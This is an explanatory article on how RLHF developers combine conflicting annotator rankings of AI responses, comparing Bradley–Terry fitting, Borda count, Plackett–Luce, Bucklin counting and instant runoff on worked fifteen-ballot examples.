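# Combining conflicting human preference labels when several AI responses are acceptable

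## Several acceptable responses and annotators who disagree

A preference label records which of two or more AI responses to the same prompt a person prefers. Developers use these labels to train language models that have already learned to predict text. The labels matter most for requests that have no answer key, such as those for advice, explanations, stories or a tactful email. On these requests, annotators (the people who compare, rank or rate the responses) often disagree, and often several of the responses are acceptable.

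A developer still has to turn the labels into something a model can train on. The developer can fit a single numerical score to all the comparisons, count ranked ballots rank by rank as some elections do, or follow the majority in each head-to-head comparison. Another option is to keep several responses instead of picking a winner. The same labels can lead to different models depending on the method.

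### From labels to a trained model

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from its earlier model, GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose work included writing good answers by hand. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

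A language model is a probability distribution over responses, so a developer can draw several different responses to one prompt. OpenAI next did this for about 33,000 prompts and had contractors rank the responses to each prompt from best to worst. It then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. In the last step, the language model wrote responses to some 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards higher-scoring responses. The language model being trained in this step is called the policy.

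Developers usually split each ranking into pairs before training the reward model. A ranking of k responses contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, so a contractor who ranks four responses supplies six comparisons and one who ranks nine supplies 36. For example, ranking four responses C, B, A, D from best to worst yields C over B, C over A, C over D, B over A, B over D and A over D. Training then pushes the preferred response's score above the other's in each pair, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred depends on the difference between the two scores.

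Pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence. They come from one person in one sitting, and someone who dislikes clarifying questions will mark the response that asks one as the loser in several pairs. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response could appear in k−1 separate updates. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single training item, which also reduced computation.

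Splitting rankings into pairs also loses information, and the fix does not restore it. "A over D" looks the same whether the annotator put A first or third. We can use the pairs to work out which response wins each head-to-head contest, but not always how many annotators put a given response first. Anyone who wants to count first places has to keep the original rankings.

Small score differences between acceptable responses matter because the last training step can turn them into large differences in how often the model gives each response. In this step, developers train the policy towards higher scores but add a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that the ideal result of this trade-off makes the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where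 β sets how hard training pushes. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives the higher-scored response about 62% of the time. With β = 10, it gives that response more than 99% of the time, even though many annotators may have liked the other one.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled comparisons, as in direct preference optimization. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) reviews this method among other alternatives. The developer still has to decide what to do when the comparisons conflict.

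### One right answer, or several acceptable ones

Human preference labels often conflict. The InstructGPT contractors had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this method to language models, reports that when the researchers labelled comparisons among four responses themselves, they agreed about 60% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 25% of the time.

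In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded samples with high disagreement, so anyone training on it would have used data that overstated how much the annotators agreed.

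Dropping the disputed samples makes sense if disagreement is measurement error, and standard RLHF rests on a similar idea. Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a common truth. For some tasks this is right. If one of two summaries contains a factual mistake and each annotator independently picks the correct summary 60% of the time, the majority among 15 annotators will be right about 79% of the time, and the majority among 101 about 98% of the time. Every additional label helps, and once the majority has found the right answer, the developer can discard the minority's labels without losing anything useful.

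Now suppose that both summaries are accurate, one short and one long, and that 60% of people prefer the short one. The labels have the same 60:40 split, but the 40% haven't made a mistake. Adding annotators makes the estimate of 60% more precise, but it can't identify the correct summary because there isn't a single correct one. A model that always writes the short summary will disappoint the 40% however many labels it trains on.

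The two cases call for different treatment, and a developer cannot tell from a single tally which one she is in. Methods for the first case have a long history. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) calls them latent-truth models and traces them to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. Such a model assumes that each item has one hidden correct label, estimates how often each annotator errs, and infers the correct label from the annotators' labels and their estimated error rates. This is a sensible way to combine several readings of the same X-ray. Applied to the summaries, it would wrongly treat people who consistently like long summaries as unreliable annotators and give their labels less weight.

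Disagreement in real label sets comes partly from inconsistent annotators and partly from reasonable differences between them. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time, so some apparent disagreement between people reflects individual inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in their data to factors such as response length and vague prompts rather than to mistakes. In one of their examples, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response describes the server in the first person and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

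Requests with more than one good answer seem to be the norm. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected short, harmless, single-turn English queries from real users and used GPT-4o to classify 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single valid answer. The ratio is rough because it depends on a language model's classifications. The study also had 25 annotators compare each pair of responses to a sample of the open-ended queries. Annotators often disagreed about which response was better, and the average ratings of competing responses were often similar.

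Asking annotators which responses are acceptable may well be better than asking which is best, but they can still disagree. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should let remembered preferences guide its answer, two annotators marked every response they considered acceptable in each of 400 situations. Both found at least one acceptable response in 354 of the situations, and they marked exactly the same set in 62% of the 400.

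### Fifteen ballots on one prompt

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, makes it possible to compare the methods. A user says that a colleague has twice taken credit for her work, and asks what she should do. The developer has four candidate responses, each standing for one way of behaving:

- **A** recommends one course of action.
- **B** asks a clarifying question first.
- **C** sets out several options with their pros and cons.
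- **D** only refers her to HR.

Fifteen annotators rank the four responses. One annotator's ranking is a *ballot*, and all the ballots on one prompt make up a *profile*. The methods that follow depend only on how many annotators chose each order, not on which annotators chose it.

| Number of ballots | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 4 | C | B | A | D |
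| 3 | B | A | C | D |
| 2 | A | C | D | B |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

There is a case for most of these orders, though the ballots do not record the annotators' reasons. One annotator may rank B first because they think advice is premature until the user explains whether the colleague did it on purpose. Another may rank it last because they think someone who has just described an upsetting situation deserves better than a question in return.

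Each ballot contains six pairwise comparisons, so the profile contains 90. Each cell in the next table gives the number of annotators who rank the row's response above the column's response.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| **B** | 7 | – | 6 | 10 |
| **C** | 7 | 9 | – | 15 |
| **D** | 3 | 5 | 0 | – |

Readers can check each cell against the ballots. For example, A ranks above B on the three ABCD ballots, the two ACDB ballots and the three CDAB ballots, and below B on the other seven, so A beats B by 8–7. A also beats C by 8–7 and D by 12–3. C beats B by 9–6 and D by 15–0, and B beats D by 10–5.

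A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that a majority prefers to each rival in a head-to-head comparison. A is the Condorcet winner here, but it would lose that status if one annotator who ranks A above C reversed the two. C loses to A by one vote but beats D unanimously. Voting methods differ on whether A's narrow wins should count for more than C's wide ones. On these fifteen ballots, fitting one score, counting rank by rank and following head-to-head majorities produce three different winners.

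A Condorcet winner may not exist. In a second profile, again with fifteen annotators but with three candidates, six annotators rank the candidates XYZ, five rank them YZX and four rank them ZXY.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 10 | 6 |
| **Y** | 5 | – | 11 |
| **Z** | 9 | 4 | – |

X beats Y by 10–5, Y beats Z by 11–4, and Z beats X by 9–6. This is a *majority cycle*. Whichever response the developer picks, a majority of annotators prefers a particular one of the others. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, and the cycle comes from combining them. No set of scores can reproduce these three majorities, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X.

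### What voting theory contributes

Social choice theory studies how groups combine individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgments, into collective outputs (List, 2013, *Social choice theory*). Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it, and it grew into a large field in the 20th century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

Arrow asked for a rule that turns any collection of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, places X above Y whenever everyone does, decides between X and Y only by how people rank those two, and does not always copy one person's ranking. He proved that no such rule exists when there are three or more candidates.

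Majority voting on each pair uses only people's rankings of those two candidates, respects unanimity and has no dictator, but on the ballots in the second profile it produces a cycle rather than a ranking. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the field's general lesson was to relax the condition about pairs, so that the group's order of X and Y may depend partly on how people rank other candidates. That leaves many possible rules, and they can disagree sharply. In the same paper's example of 23 ballots on three candidates, three well-known methods each put a different candidate first. Relaxing the condition also means that the other candidates on the ballot can affect the result. In preference labelling, these are usually whatever responses the developer happened to sample from a model, whereas the candidates in a political election are people who decided to run.

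## Fitting one score to pairwise comparisons

The standard reward model gives each response a single score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the labels as well as possible. This method requires little work from annotators. One person can compare A with B, another can compare B with C, and the developer can pool the two labels without asking anyone to rank all the responses. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) makes the usual argument that comparing objects two at a time is much easier than ranking all of them at once, and that a statistical model can assemble the overall ranking afterwards.

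A model fitted this way can also score responses that no annotator has read, as InstructGPT's reward model did in the last step of training. Counting votes can't do this, because those responses have no votes. Any replacement for the standard method must also be able to score them.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Write s(i) for the score of response i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response i to response j is

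P(i over j) = σ(s(i) − s(j)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gaps matter, so we can add the same number to every score, or fix one score at 0, without changing any prediction.

An equivalent form, easier to use by hand, gives each response a strength equal to exp(s). The odds that an annotator prefers i to j are then i's strength divided by j's. This lets the model link separate comparisons by multiplying their odds. If the odds are 3 to 2 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over C, they must be 9 to 4 for A over C, a probability of 69%, even if nobody compared A with C.

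Training needs a measure of how badly a set of scores fits the labels. For each label, the logistic loss is

−log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other response).

The loss is about 0.1 if the scores give the annotator's actual choice a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if they give it 10%, so confident wrong predictions produce the largest losses. Minimising the total loss over all labels yields the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

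Fitting scores to comparisons is easy when each response has its own free score. In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) prove that the loss is convex for a family of such models, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. They also show that with a mild penalty on extreme scores, a response's score rises as it wins more comparisons, and one new comparison can shift the scores only by a bounded amount. Developers train neural networks on the same loss, but without these guarantees, because a network's scores all depend on shared weights.

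The model can represent disagreement only as a small gap between scores. A 60:40 split becomes a gap of about 0.41, whether the minority made mistakes or had different tastes.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

A response's *Borda score* is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins against all rivals across all ballots. With four responses, each ballot gives three points to the first, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last. If annotators compare every pair equally often and each response's score can vary independently, minimising the logistic loss ranks the responses in order of their Borda scores.

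Suppose n annotators each compare every pair, and let w(i, j) be the number who prefer i to j, so that w(i, j) + w(j, i) = n. The pair i and j contributes this much to the total loss:

−w(i, j) log σ(s(i) − s(j)) − w(j, i) log σ(s(j) − s(i)).

Differentiating with respect to s(i) gives

n σ(s(i) − s(j)) − w(i, j).

The first term is the number of times the model predicts that i will beat j, and the second is the number of times it did. At the minimum these differences must add up to zero over all of i's rivals, which means that

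n × [sum over rivals j of σ(s(i) − s(j))] = Borda score of i.

The best fit therefore gives every response the right total number of wins, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

One obstacle remains before we can compare two responses, which is that they face different rivals, since no response meets itself. We can remove it by adding an imaginary contest between each response and its own copy. The model predicts a 50% chance there, so both sides of the equation grow by n/2:

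Borda score of i + n/2 = n × [sum over all responses k of σ(s(i) − s(k))].

Every response is now compared with the same set of responses, so the right-hand side is the same function of s(i) for each one. This function always rises with s(i) because the logistic curve always rises. So one response has a higher s(i) than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The balance between predicted and actual wins depends on the logistic curve. With a different S-shaped curve, some errors would count more than others. The last step needs only a curve that always rises. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) allows curves with flat stretches, where two responses can have different scores but the same predicted results. It recommends ranking by predicted Borda count instead of score.

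The proof also assumes that a best set of finite scores exists. If one response wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the condition that rules this out, which Lester Ford published in 1957. For every split of the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that beats some member of the other group at least once. Real labels often fail this test, since the top response on any single ballot is unbeaten. A small penalty on the squared scores fixes the problem. It preserves the Borda order because it only adds another term that rises with s(i).

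### The method applied to the fifteen ballots

Each response's Borda score on the fifteen ballots is the sum of its wins in the table of pairwise results. C wins 7 + 9 + 15 = 31 comparisons and A wins 8 + 8 + 12 = 28.

| Response | Borda score | Fitted score | Strength as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** (several options) | 31 | 1.83 | 40% |
| **A** (one recommendation) | 28 | 1.60 | 32% |
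| **B** (clarifying question) | 23 | 1.22 | 22% |
| **D** (refers her to HR) | 8 | 0 | 6% |

Readers can reproduce the fitted scores in a spreadsheet. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which uses the model to rank scientific proposals, describes a standard procedure. It starts with equal strengths and updates them in repeated passes. Each pass replaces a response's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum over its rivals. Each rival's term in that sum is the number of comparisons between the two responses divided by their combined strength. On these ballots, the first pass makes the strengths proportional to the Borda scores, with shares of 34%, 31%, 26% and 9%. Further passes spread the strengths out until they settle at the values in the table. The fitted scores are the logarithms of these strengths, shifted so that D has 0.

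The method ranks C first, although eight of the fifteen annotators prefer A to C. Comparing the model's predictions with the ballots shows why.

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8/15 = 0.53 | 0.59 |
| A over C | 8/15 = 0.53 | 0.44 |
| A over D | 12/15 = 0.80 | 0.83 |
| B over D | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0.77 |
| C over B | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C over D | 15/15 = 1.00 | 0.86 |

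C beats D on all fifteen ballots, but the model predicts only about 12.9 wins. Lowering D's score would bring that prediction closer to fifteen, but it would also worsen the model's overestimates of how often A and B beat D. Because C's predicted wins must total 31, the model predicts about 1.4 too many wins over A and 0.7 too many over B. The extra wins over A turn C's narrow loss to A into a predicted win.

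C's lead therefore depends on its contest with D. If the developer had never collected the fifteen labels that compare C with D, the best fit to the other 75 would put A first, ahead of C by about 0.04. This also shows that the theorem can fail when annotators don't compare all pairs equally often, a limit that *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out when it restates the result. Real comparisons are rarely spread evenly across pairs. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that annotation pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial responses, which changes the rule that training implements.

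The last training step can turn the fitted gap of 0.23 between C and A into a large difference in how often the model gives each response. If the starting model gives all four responses equally often, C appears 40% of the time and A 32% at β = 1, as in the last column of the first table. At β = 10, training favors higher-scoring responses much more strongly, and C appears about 91% of the time and A about 9%.

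All of this also applies to direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model but uses the same logistic loss, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains. The score in the formula becomes a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving the response and the starting model's. In the ideal case, the probability therefore grows by the largest factor for the responses with the highest Borda scores.

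### From tournaments to hidden context

Halpern and colleagues trace the balance between predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating the results of tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. These early authors assumed that the comparisons follow the model, as they might if each player had a fixed strength and luck decided the rest, but the derivation holds for any labels, however the annotators arrived at them. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) states the link to voting in a form close to the one above.

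Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, or inconsistency in the annotator's choices. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response has to average over hidden context, and the theorem shows that it does so by Borda count.

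Suppose the value each annotator places on a response equals an average value plus a random deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition the learned scores rank the responses by average value. Treating disagreement as noise works well under these conditions, which may roughly describe annotators checking summaries for factual mistakes.

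The result can fail when some responses divide people more than others. In the paper's synthetic experiment, options lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its position on the scale. Above 0.8, half the population values an option at twice its position and the other half values it at zero. An option at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, more than an option at 0.79. But the option at 0.79, which everyone moderately likes, has a much higher Borda score (about 0.89 versus 0.50, as a share of all comparisons). When the researchers fitted a standard preference model to simulated comparisons, its scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average values.

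The method can even fail to pick a response that a majority prefers to each alternative and that has the highest average value. The appendix of the same paper gives an example with three options. The first has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. The second has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, and the third has a value of 2 for everyone. The first option beats each of the others by 60% to 40% and has an average value of 6, against 2.8 and 2. But the second beats the third by 90% to 10%, which is enough to give it the highest Borda score and the highest fitted score. The fifteen ballots have the same structure, with D in place of the third option, which loses to the second by a wide margin.

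Another consequence is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Six of the fifteen annotators prefer A to C and rank C third and D last. If any four of them swapped C and D on their ballots, C would fall to 27 points and A would win with 28. They would need a fair idea of how the others were voting, which paid contractors usually don't have. The risk is more serious when members of the public supply the labels and care about the result.

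Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to make the disagreement visible, using reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. The distribution distinguishes a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of raters love. They trained these models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which one part records which response raters found more helpful and another records which they found less harmful. In one version of the method, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels. When they pooled the two parts without telling the model which instructions a rater had followed, the figure fell to 53%.

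The distributions helped the reward models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In the team's tests, a standard reward model trained on the pooled labels preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The best distributional model cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on the helpfulness labels fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from subtracting points from responses with widely spread scores. Without that deduction, the distributional models did worse than the standard one, preferring the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time. The deduction makes sense when the dispute is between helpfulness and harm, but for requests for advice or stories it would count against any good response that some people dislike.

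### Fitting whole rankings

A developer who has complete ballots can fit one score per response without splitting the ballots into pairs. The usual tool is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all the candidates, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses still available. For the ballot ABCD, the probability is

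[A / (A + B + C + D)] × [B / (B + C + D)] × [C / (C + D)],

where each letter stands for that response's strength. With only two candidates, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The two approaches count the evidence differently. Splitting the ranking ABCD into pairs produces six comparisons, which the standard loss treats as separate events. Six comparisons can turn out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those correspond to a possible ranking of four responses. Plackett–Luce assigns probability only to those 24 and counts the ranking as three choices.

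The fitted scores can differ as well. For example, if two annotators rank three candidates XYZ and ZYX, every pair is tied at one win each, so all three candidates have the same Borda score and Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores. The best Plackett–Luce fit gives Y a strength √2 times that of X or Z, about 41% more. Neither annotator ranks Y first, but both choose it over the one other candidate left at the second step. The pairwise totals omit this information, so Plackett–Luce does not, in general, rank by Borda score.

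On the fifteen ballots, the two models give the same order. Plackett–Luce gives C 38% of the total strength, A 33%, B 22% and D 7%. The score gap between C and A shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14, and the predicted share of annotators who prefer A to C rises from 0.44 to 0.46, which is still below one half even though most annotators prefer A. Plackett–Luce makes better use of the labels by keeping each ballot whole, but it still has to place every response on one scale.

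### Broad acceptability or blandness

A defender of the Borda count can argue that C should be ranked first. Suppose that each annotator finds responses acceptable down to some point in their ranking, and that we don't know where that point is. MacIver (2016) considers voters who approve their top few candidates, with the number chosen at random from one up to all but the last. The candidate with the highest expected number of approvals is then the Borda winner. With four responses, an annotator's first choice is always acceptable, their second is acceptable two times in three, and their third one time in three. The expected number of annotators who find a response acceptable is therefore its Borda score divided by three, or 10.3 for C and 9.3 for A. This is a good reason to choose C if a developer can give only one answer and wants as many people as possible to find it acceptable.

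Another argument appeals to strength of preference. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition about pairs is too strict, because a rule based only on how people rank the two candidates can't account for how strongly they prefer one to the other. His weaker condition lets the result also depend on how many candidates each voter places between the two. Only the Borda count satisfies both this condition and several others that nearly all voting rules in use satisfy. Maskin's proof assumed a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended it to finite groups by adding the condition that small changes in voters' preferences shouldn't affect the result too much.

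The fifteen ballots show what the weaker condition permits. Of the eight annotators who rank A above C, five rank them next to each other. All seven who rank C above A put another response in between. If each place of difference counts as one point, A gains 11 points from its supporters and C gains 14, which accounts for C's three-point lead.

However, the number of places between two responses depends on which other responses the developer put on the ballot. For three of C's seven supporters, the only response between C and A is D, the referral to HR, which nobody ranks first. Without D, A and C would tie at 16 points each, even though no annotator would have changed their mind about either one. The number of places is therefore a rough substitute for strength of preference.

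The older complaint about the Borda count, which Halpern and colleagues repeat for reward models, is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This doesn't apply to C, which has the most first places as well as the highest total. Suppose instead that a user asks for a short poem and the developer has four candidates: an odd free-verse poem, a strict sonnet, a competent greeting-card verse and a weaker greeting-card verse. Eight annotators rank them free verse, competent verse, weaker verse, sonnet. Seven rank them sonnet, competent verse, weaker verse, free verse.

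The Borda scores are 30 for the competent verse, 24 for the free verse, 21 for the sonnet and 15 for the weaker verse. The standard method puts the competent verse first, although no annotator did and eight of the fifteen put the free verse first.

Training a policy hard on these scores would lead it to write the competent greeting-card verse almost every time. That verse is everybody's second choice and nobody's last, so it would be a reasonable compromise if everyone had to read the same poem. But a language model can write a new poem for every request, and each of the fifteen annotators would prefer one of the two distinctive poems.

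## Counting rank by rank until a majority is reached

Eight of the fifteen annotators in the poem example put the free-verse poem first, yet a greeting-card verse that nobody put first has a higher fitted score. A developer who thinks a majority's favourite should win can start by counting first places. If no response has a majority, she adds second places, then third places, until one does.

This rank-by-rank count is called Bucklin voting, after James W. Bucklin, who promoted it in Grand Junction, Colorado, in 1909. The Marquis de Condorcet had proposed it in 1793. Most evidence about how people behave under it comes from early twentieth-century American elections.

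### The procedure

With n ballots, a majority means more than n/2. The count has four steps:

1. Start with r = 1.
2. For each response, count the ballots that place it r-th or higher.
3. If at least one response has a majority, stop. The response with the highest count wins.
4. If none has, increase r by 1 and go back to step 2. If the ballots run out of ranks, the response with the highest count wins without a majority.

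On the fifteen ballots about the colleague who takes credit, a majority is eight.

| Response | First place | First or second | First, second or third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (one recommendation) | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| **B** (clarifying question) | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| **C** (several options) | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| **D** (refers her to HR) | 0 | 3 | 5 |

C leads on first places with seven, one short of a majority. Adding the second places gives A, B and C each a majority, and B wins with ten. The count stops there, so the last column has no effect. If it went one more round, A and C would each have all fifteen ballots and B would still have ten.

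Ties need a separate rule. The City of Grand Junction (1909) charter broke them in favour of the candidate with more first choices, then the one with more second choices, and finally by lot. It also removed the candidate with the fewest votes after each round without a majority, which textbook versions leave out. Bucklin (1911), in *The Grand Junction Plan of City Government and Its Results*, explains that the city did this to give each choice more power over the choices after it. On the fifteen ballots, this step would remove D after the first round, and B would still win.

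Annotators may also want to rank two responses equally. The simplest rule gives each of them a full vote in the round where the tie occurs. Grand Junction did this in the third column of its ballot, where voters could mark as many of the remaining names as they liked. Under this rule, however, an annotator who ties two responses for first place casts two votes in the first round, while an annotator with a single first choice casts one. Splitting the vote avoids this by giving two responses that share first and second place half a vote each in the first round and a full vote each from the second round on.

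If an annotator ranks only some of the responses, the unranked ones get no votes from that ballot, but the ballot still counts towards n. Grand Junction likewise defined a majority as more than half of all ballots cast, regardless of how many voters ranked only one candidate. With enough short ballots, no response reaches a majority and step 4 decides the result.

Bucklin described leaving a name blank as a way of voting against that candidate. This makes sense in an election, where every voter sees every name, but not when a blank means that the annotator never saw the response. A developer who shows different responses to different annotators therefore can't use the count without modifying it, whereas pairwise fitting handles such data easily.

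### Median ranks and majority judgment

The rank at which a response first reaches a majority is its median rank, which is the eighth of the fifteen ranks annotators gave it, ordered from best to worst. For A, B and C it is second place, and for D it is fourth. With an even number of ballots, it is the worse of the two middle ranks. The rank-by-rank count therefore picks the response with the best median rank or, if several share it, the one among them that the most ballots place at that rank or higher.

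Like any median, this one is insensitive to the extremes. The five annotators who rank B last could move it up to third place without changing B's median or the result.

*Majority judgment*, a method developed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, applies the same idea to verbal grades such as "excellent", "acceptable" and "poor". Each annotator grades every response separately, and the response with the best median grade wins. An annotator who ranks B second reveals only that one other response was better, and may consider B excellent or barely passable. Grades let the annotator call any number of responses acceptable, including none.

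When several responses share the best median grade, majority judgment removes one copy of that grade from each and finds the medians again, repeating until they differ. This can produce a different winner from the rank-by-rank count. The fifteen annotators gave no grades, but we can see the difference by treating their ranks as if they were grades:

- A, B and C all start with a median of second place.
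- After one removal, A's median falls to third place and A drops out.
- After another removal, C's median rises to first place while B's stays at second, so C wins.

C does well because more ballots rank it above its median (seven firsts) than below it (six thirds). B has three firsts and five lasts. B wins the rank-by-rank count because more ballots place it second or higher, and the count doesn't distinguish firsts from seconds. So B's win depends as much on the tie-break as on the median.

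### Instant runoff

*Instant runoff* also starts from first places, but then eliminates candidates one at a time. Larimer County's *Ranked Voting*, a guide for voters in Colorado, explains that if no candidate has a majority, officials eliminate the one with the fewest votes and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice. They repeat this until someone has a majority.

On the fifteen ballots, instant runoff eliminates D first. D has no first places, so no ballots transfer. B is eliminated next with three first places, and all three of those annotators rank A second. Their ballots raise A's count from five to eight, so A beats C by 8–7. Instant runoff picks A, while the rank-by-rank count picks B and the fitted score picks C.

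The two counts treat the four annotators who rank C first and B second differently. Instant runoff never uses their second choices, because C survives to the last round. The rank-by-rank count adds their second choices to B's total while their first choices still count for C. By ranking honestly, these annotators help defeat their own favourite, since without their four votes B would have six and C would win with nine.

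This can't happen under instant runoff, and Boulder County tells its voters that ranking other candidates does not harm their first choice. But instant runoff works less well when several responses are acceptable. It removes B because only three annotators rank it first, even though seven more rank it second. A response that everyone ranks second would be eliminated first, even if a majority preferred it to each rival in turn.

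Under instant runoff, moving a response up on some ballots can also make it lose, because the change may alter which rival is eliminated first and which rivals remain. Moving a response up never hurts it under the rank-by-rank count.

### How far down the list a majority must go

When the model can give only one response and most annotators would be content with several of the candidates, it matters more how many annotators get a response they like than who gets their favourite. The rank-by-rank count finds the smallest number of top places within which some response appears on a majority of ballots. For the fifteen ballots, that number is two. Ten annotators have B in their top two, nine have C and eight have A.

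This method amounts to counting approvals as if every annotator approved the same number of responses. That number starts at one and increases until a majority approves the same response. MacIver's argument for the Borda count assumed instead that the number varies at random from one annotator to the next. Both assumptions are guesses, because a ranking doesn't show how many responses an annotator finds acceptable.

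The method also offers some protection against bland winners. A response with a majority of first places always wins, so the free-verse poem wins at once with eight of the fifteen first places on the poem ballots. But this protection is fragile. If one of those eight annotators moves the competent greeting-card verse from second place to first, the free verse and the sonnet have seven first places each. No response then has a majority, so the count goes on to second places, and the competent verse wins with all fifteen ballots.

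The result on the main example is harder to defend. The method chooses B, although five of the fifteen annotators rank it last and it beats only the referral to HR head to head. It chooses B over A, the Condorcet winner, and over C, which has more first places than B and no last places.

The case for B is that ten annotators ranked it first or second, more than any other response. But this gives no weight to how the remaining five feel. B may be a good choice if they find a clarifying question mildly annoying, but if they think it would hurt someone who is already upset, the developer should want to know that a third of her annotators object. She can't learn this from the count, because it stops before reaching the ranks where they put B.

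With few responses, the count always stops early. Fifteen complete ballots on four responses contain thirty first and second places, an average of 7.5 per response. At least one response must therefore have eight or more, which is a majority, so the count never goes past second place. In general, with m responses and complete ballots, the count ends no later than the first rank beyond m/2, which is the fifth rank for nine responses.

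With four responses and an odd number of annotators, the winner is the response that a majority ranks first, if there is one, and otherwise the response with the most first and second places combined. The order of an annotator's bottom two responses makes no difference, so a developer who counts this way doesn't need to pay for complete rankings.

### Elections in which voters withheld their second choices

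Bucklin wanted to replace primaries and second elections with a single ballot and to stop well-organised minorities from winning. The system's first test was a six-way race for mayor of Grand Junction in November 1909. News From The States' *Ranked choice voting movement has Grand Junction roots* recounts that the Socialist candidate, Thomas Todd, trailed two rivals on first choices but won after officials added the second and third choices. The result appalled the system's critics, although Bucklin thought the new ballot had captured the real will of the people.

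More than sixty other cities adopted the method, including Denver, San Francisco and Cleveland. Lower choices sometimes mattered a good deal. According to the Denver Public Library, the count in Denver's 1923 mayoral election went to third choices before Ben Stapleton, a candidate backed by the Ku Klux Klan, defeated the incumbent. Stapleton lost the office in 1931, when the count again went to third choices.

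In many places, though, voters marked few lower choices or none. In Cleveland's 1921 mayoral election, 72% of voters marked only a first choice. FairVote, an organisation that favours instant runoff, reports that in 16 Alabama primary races between 1916 and 1930, an average of 13% of voters marked a second choice. Adding the second choices changed the winner in only one of those races and never produced a majority.

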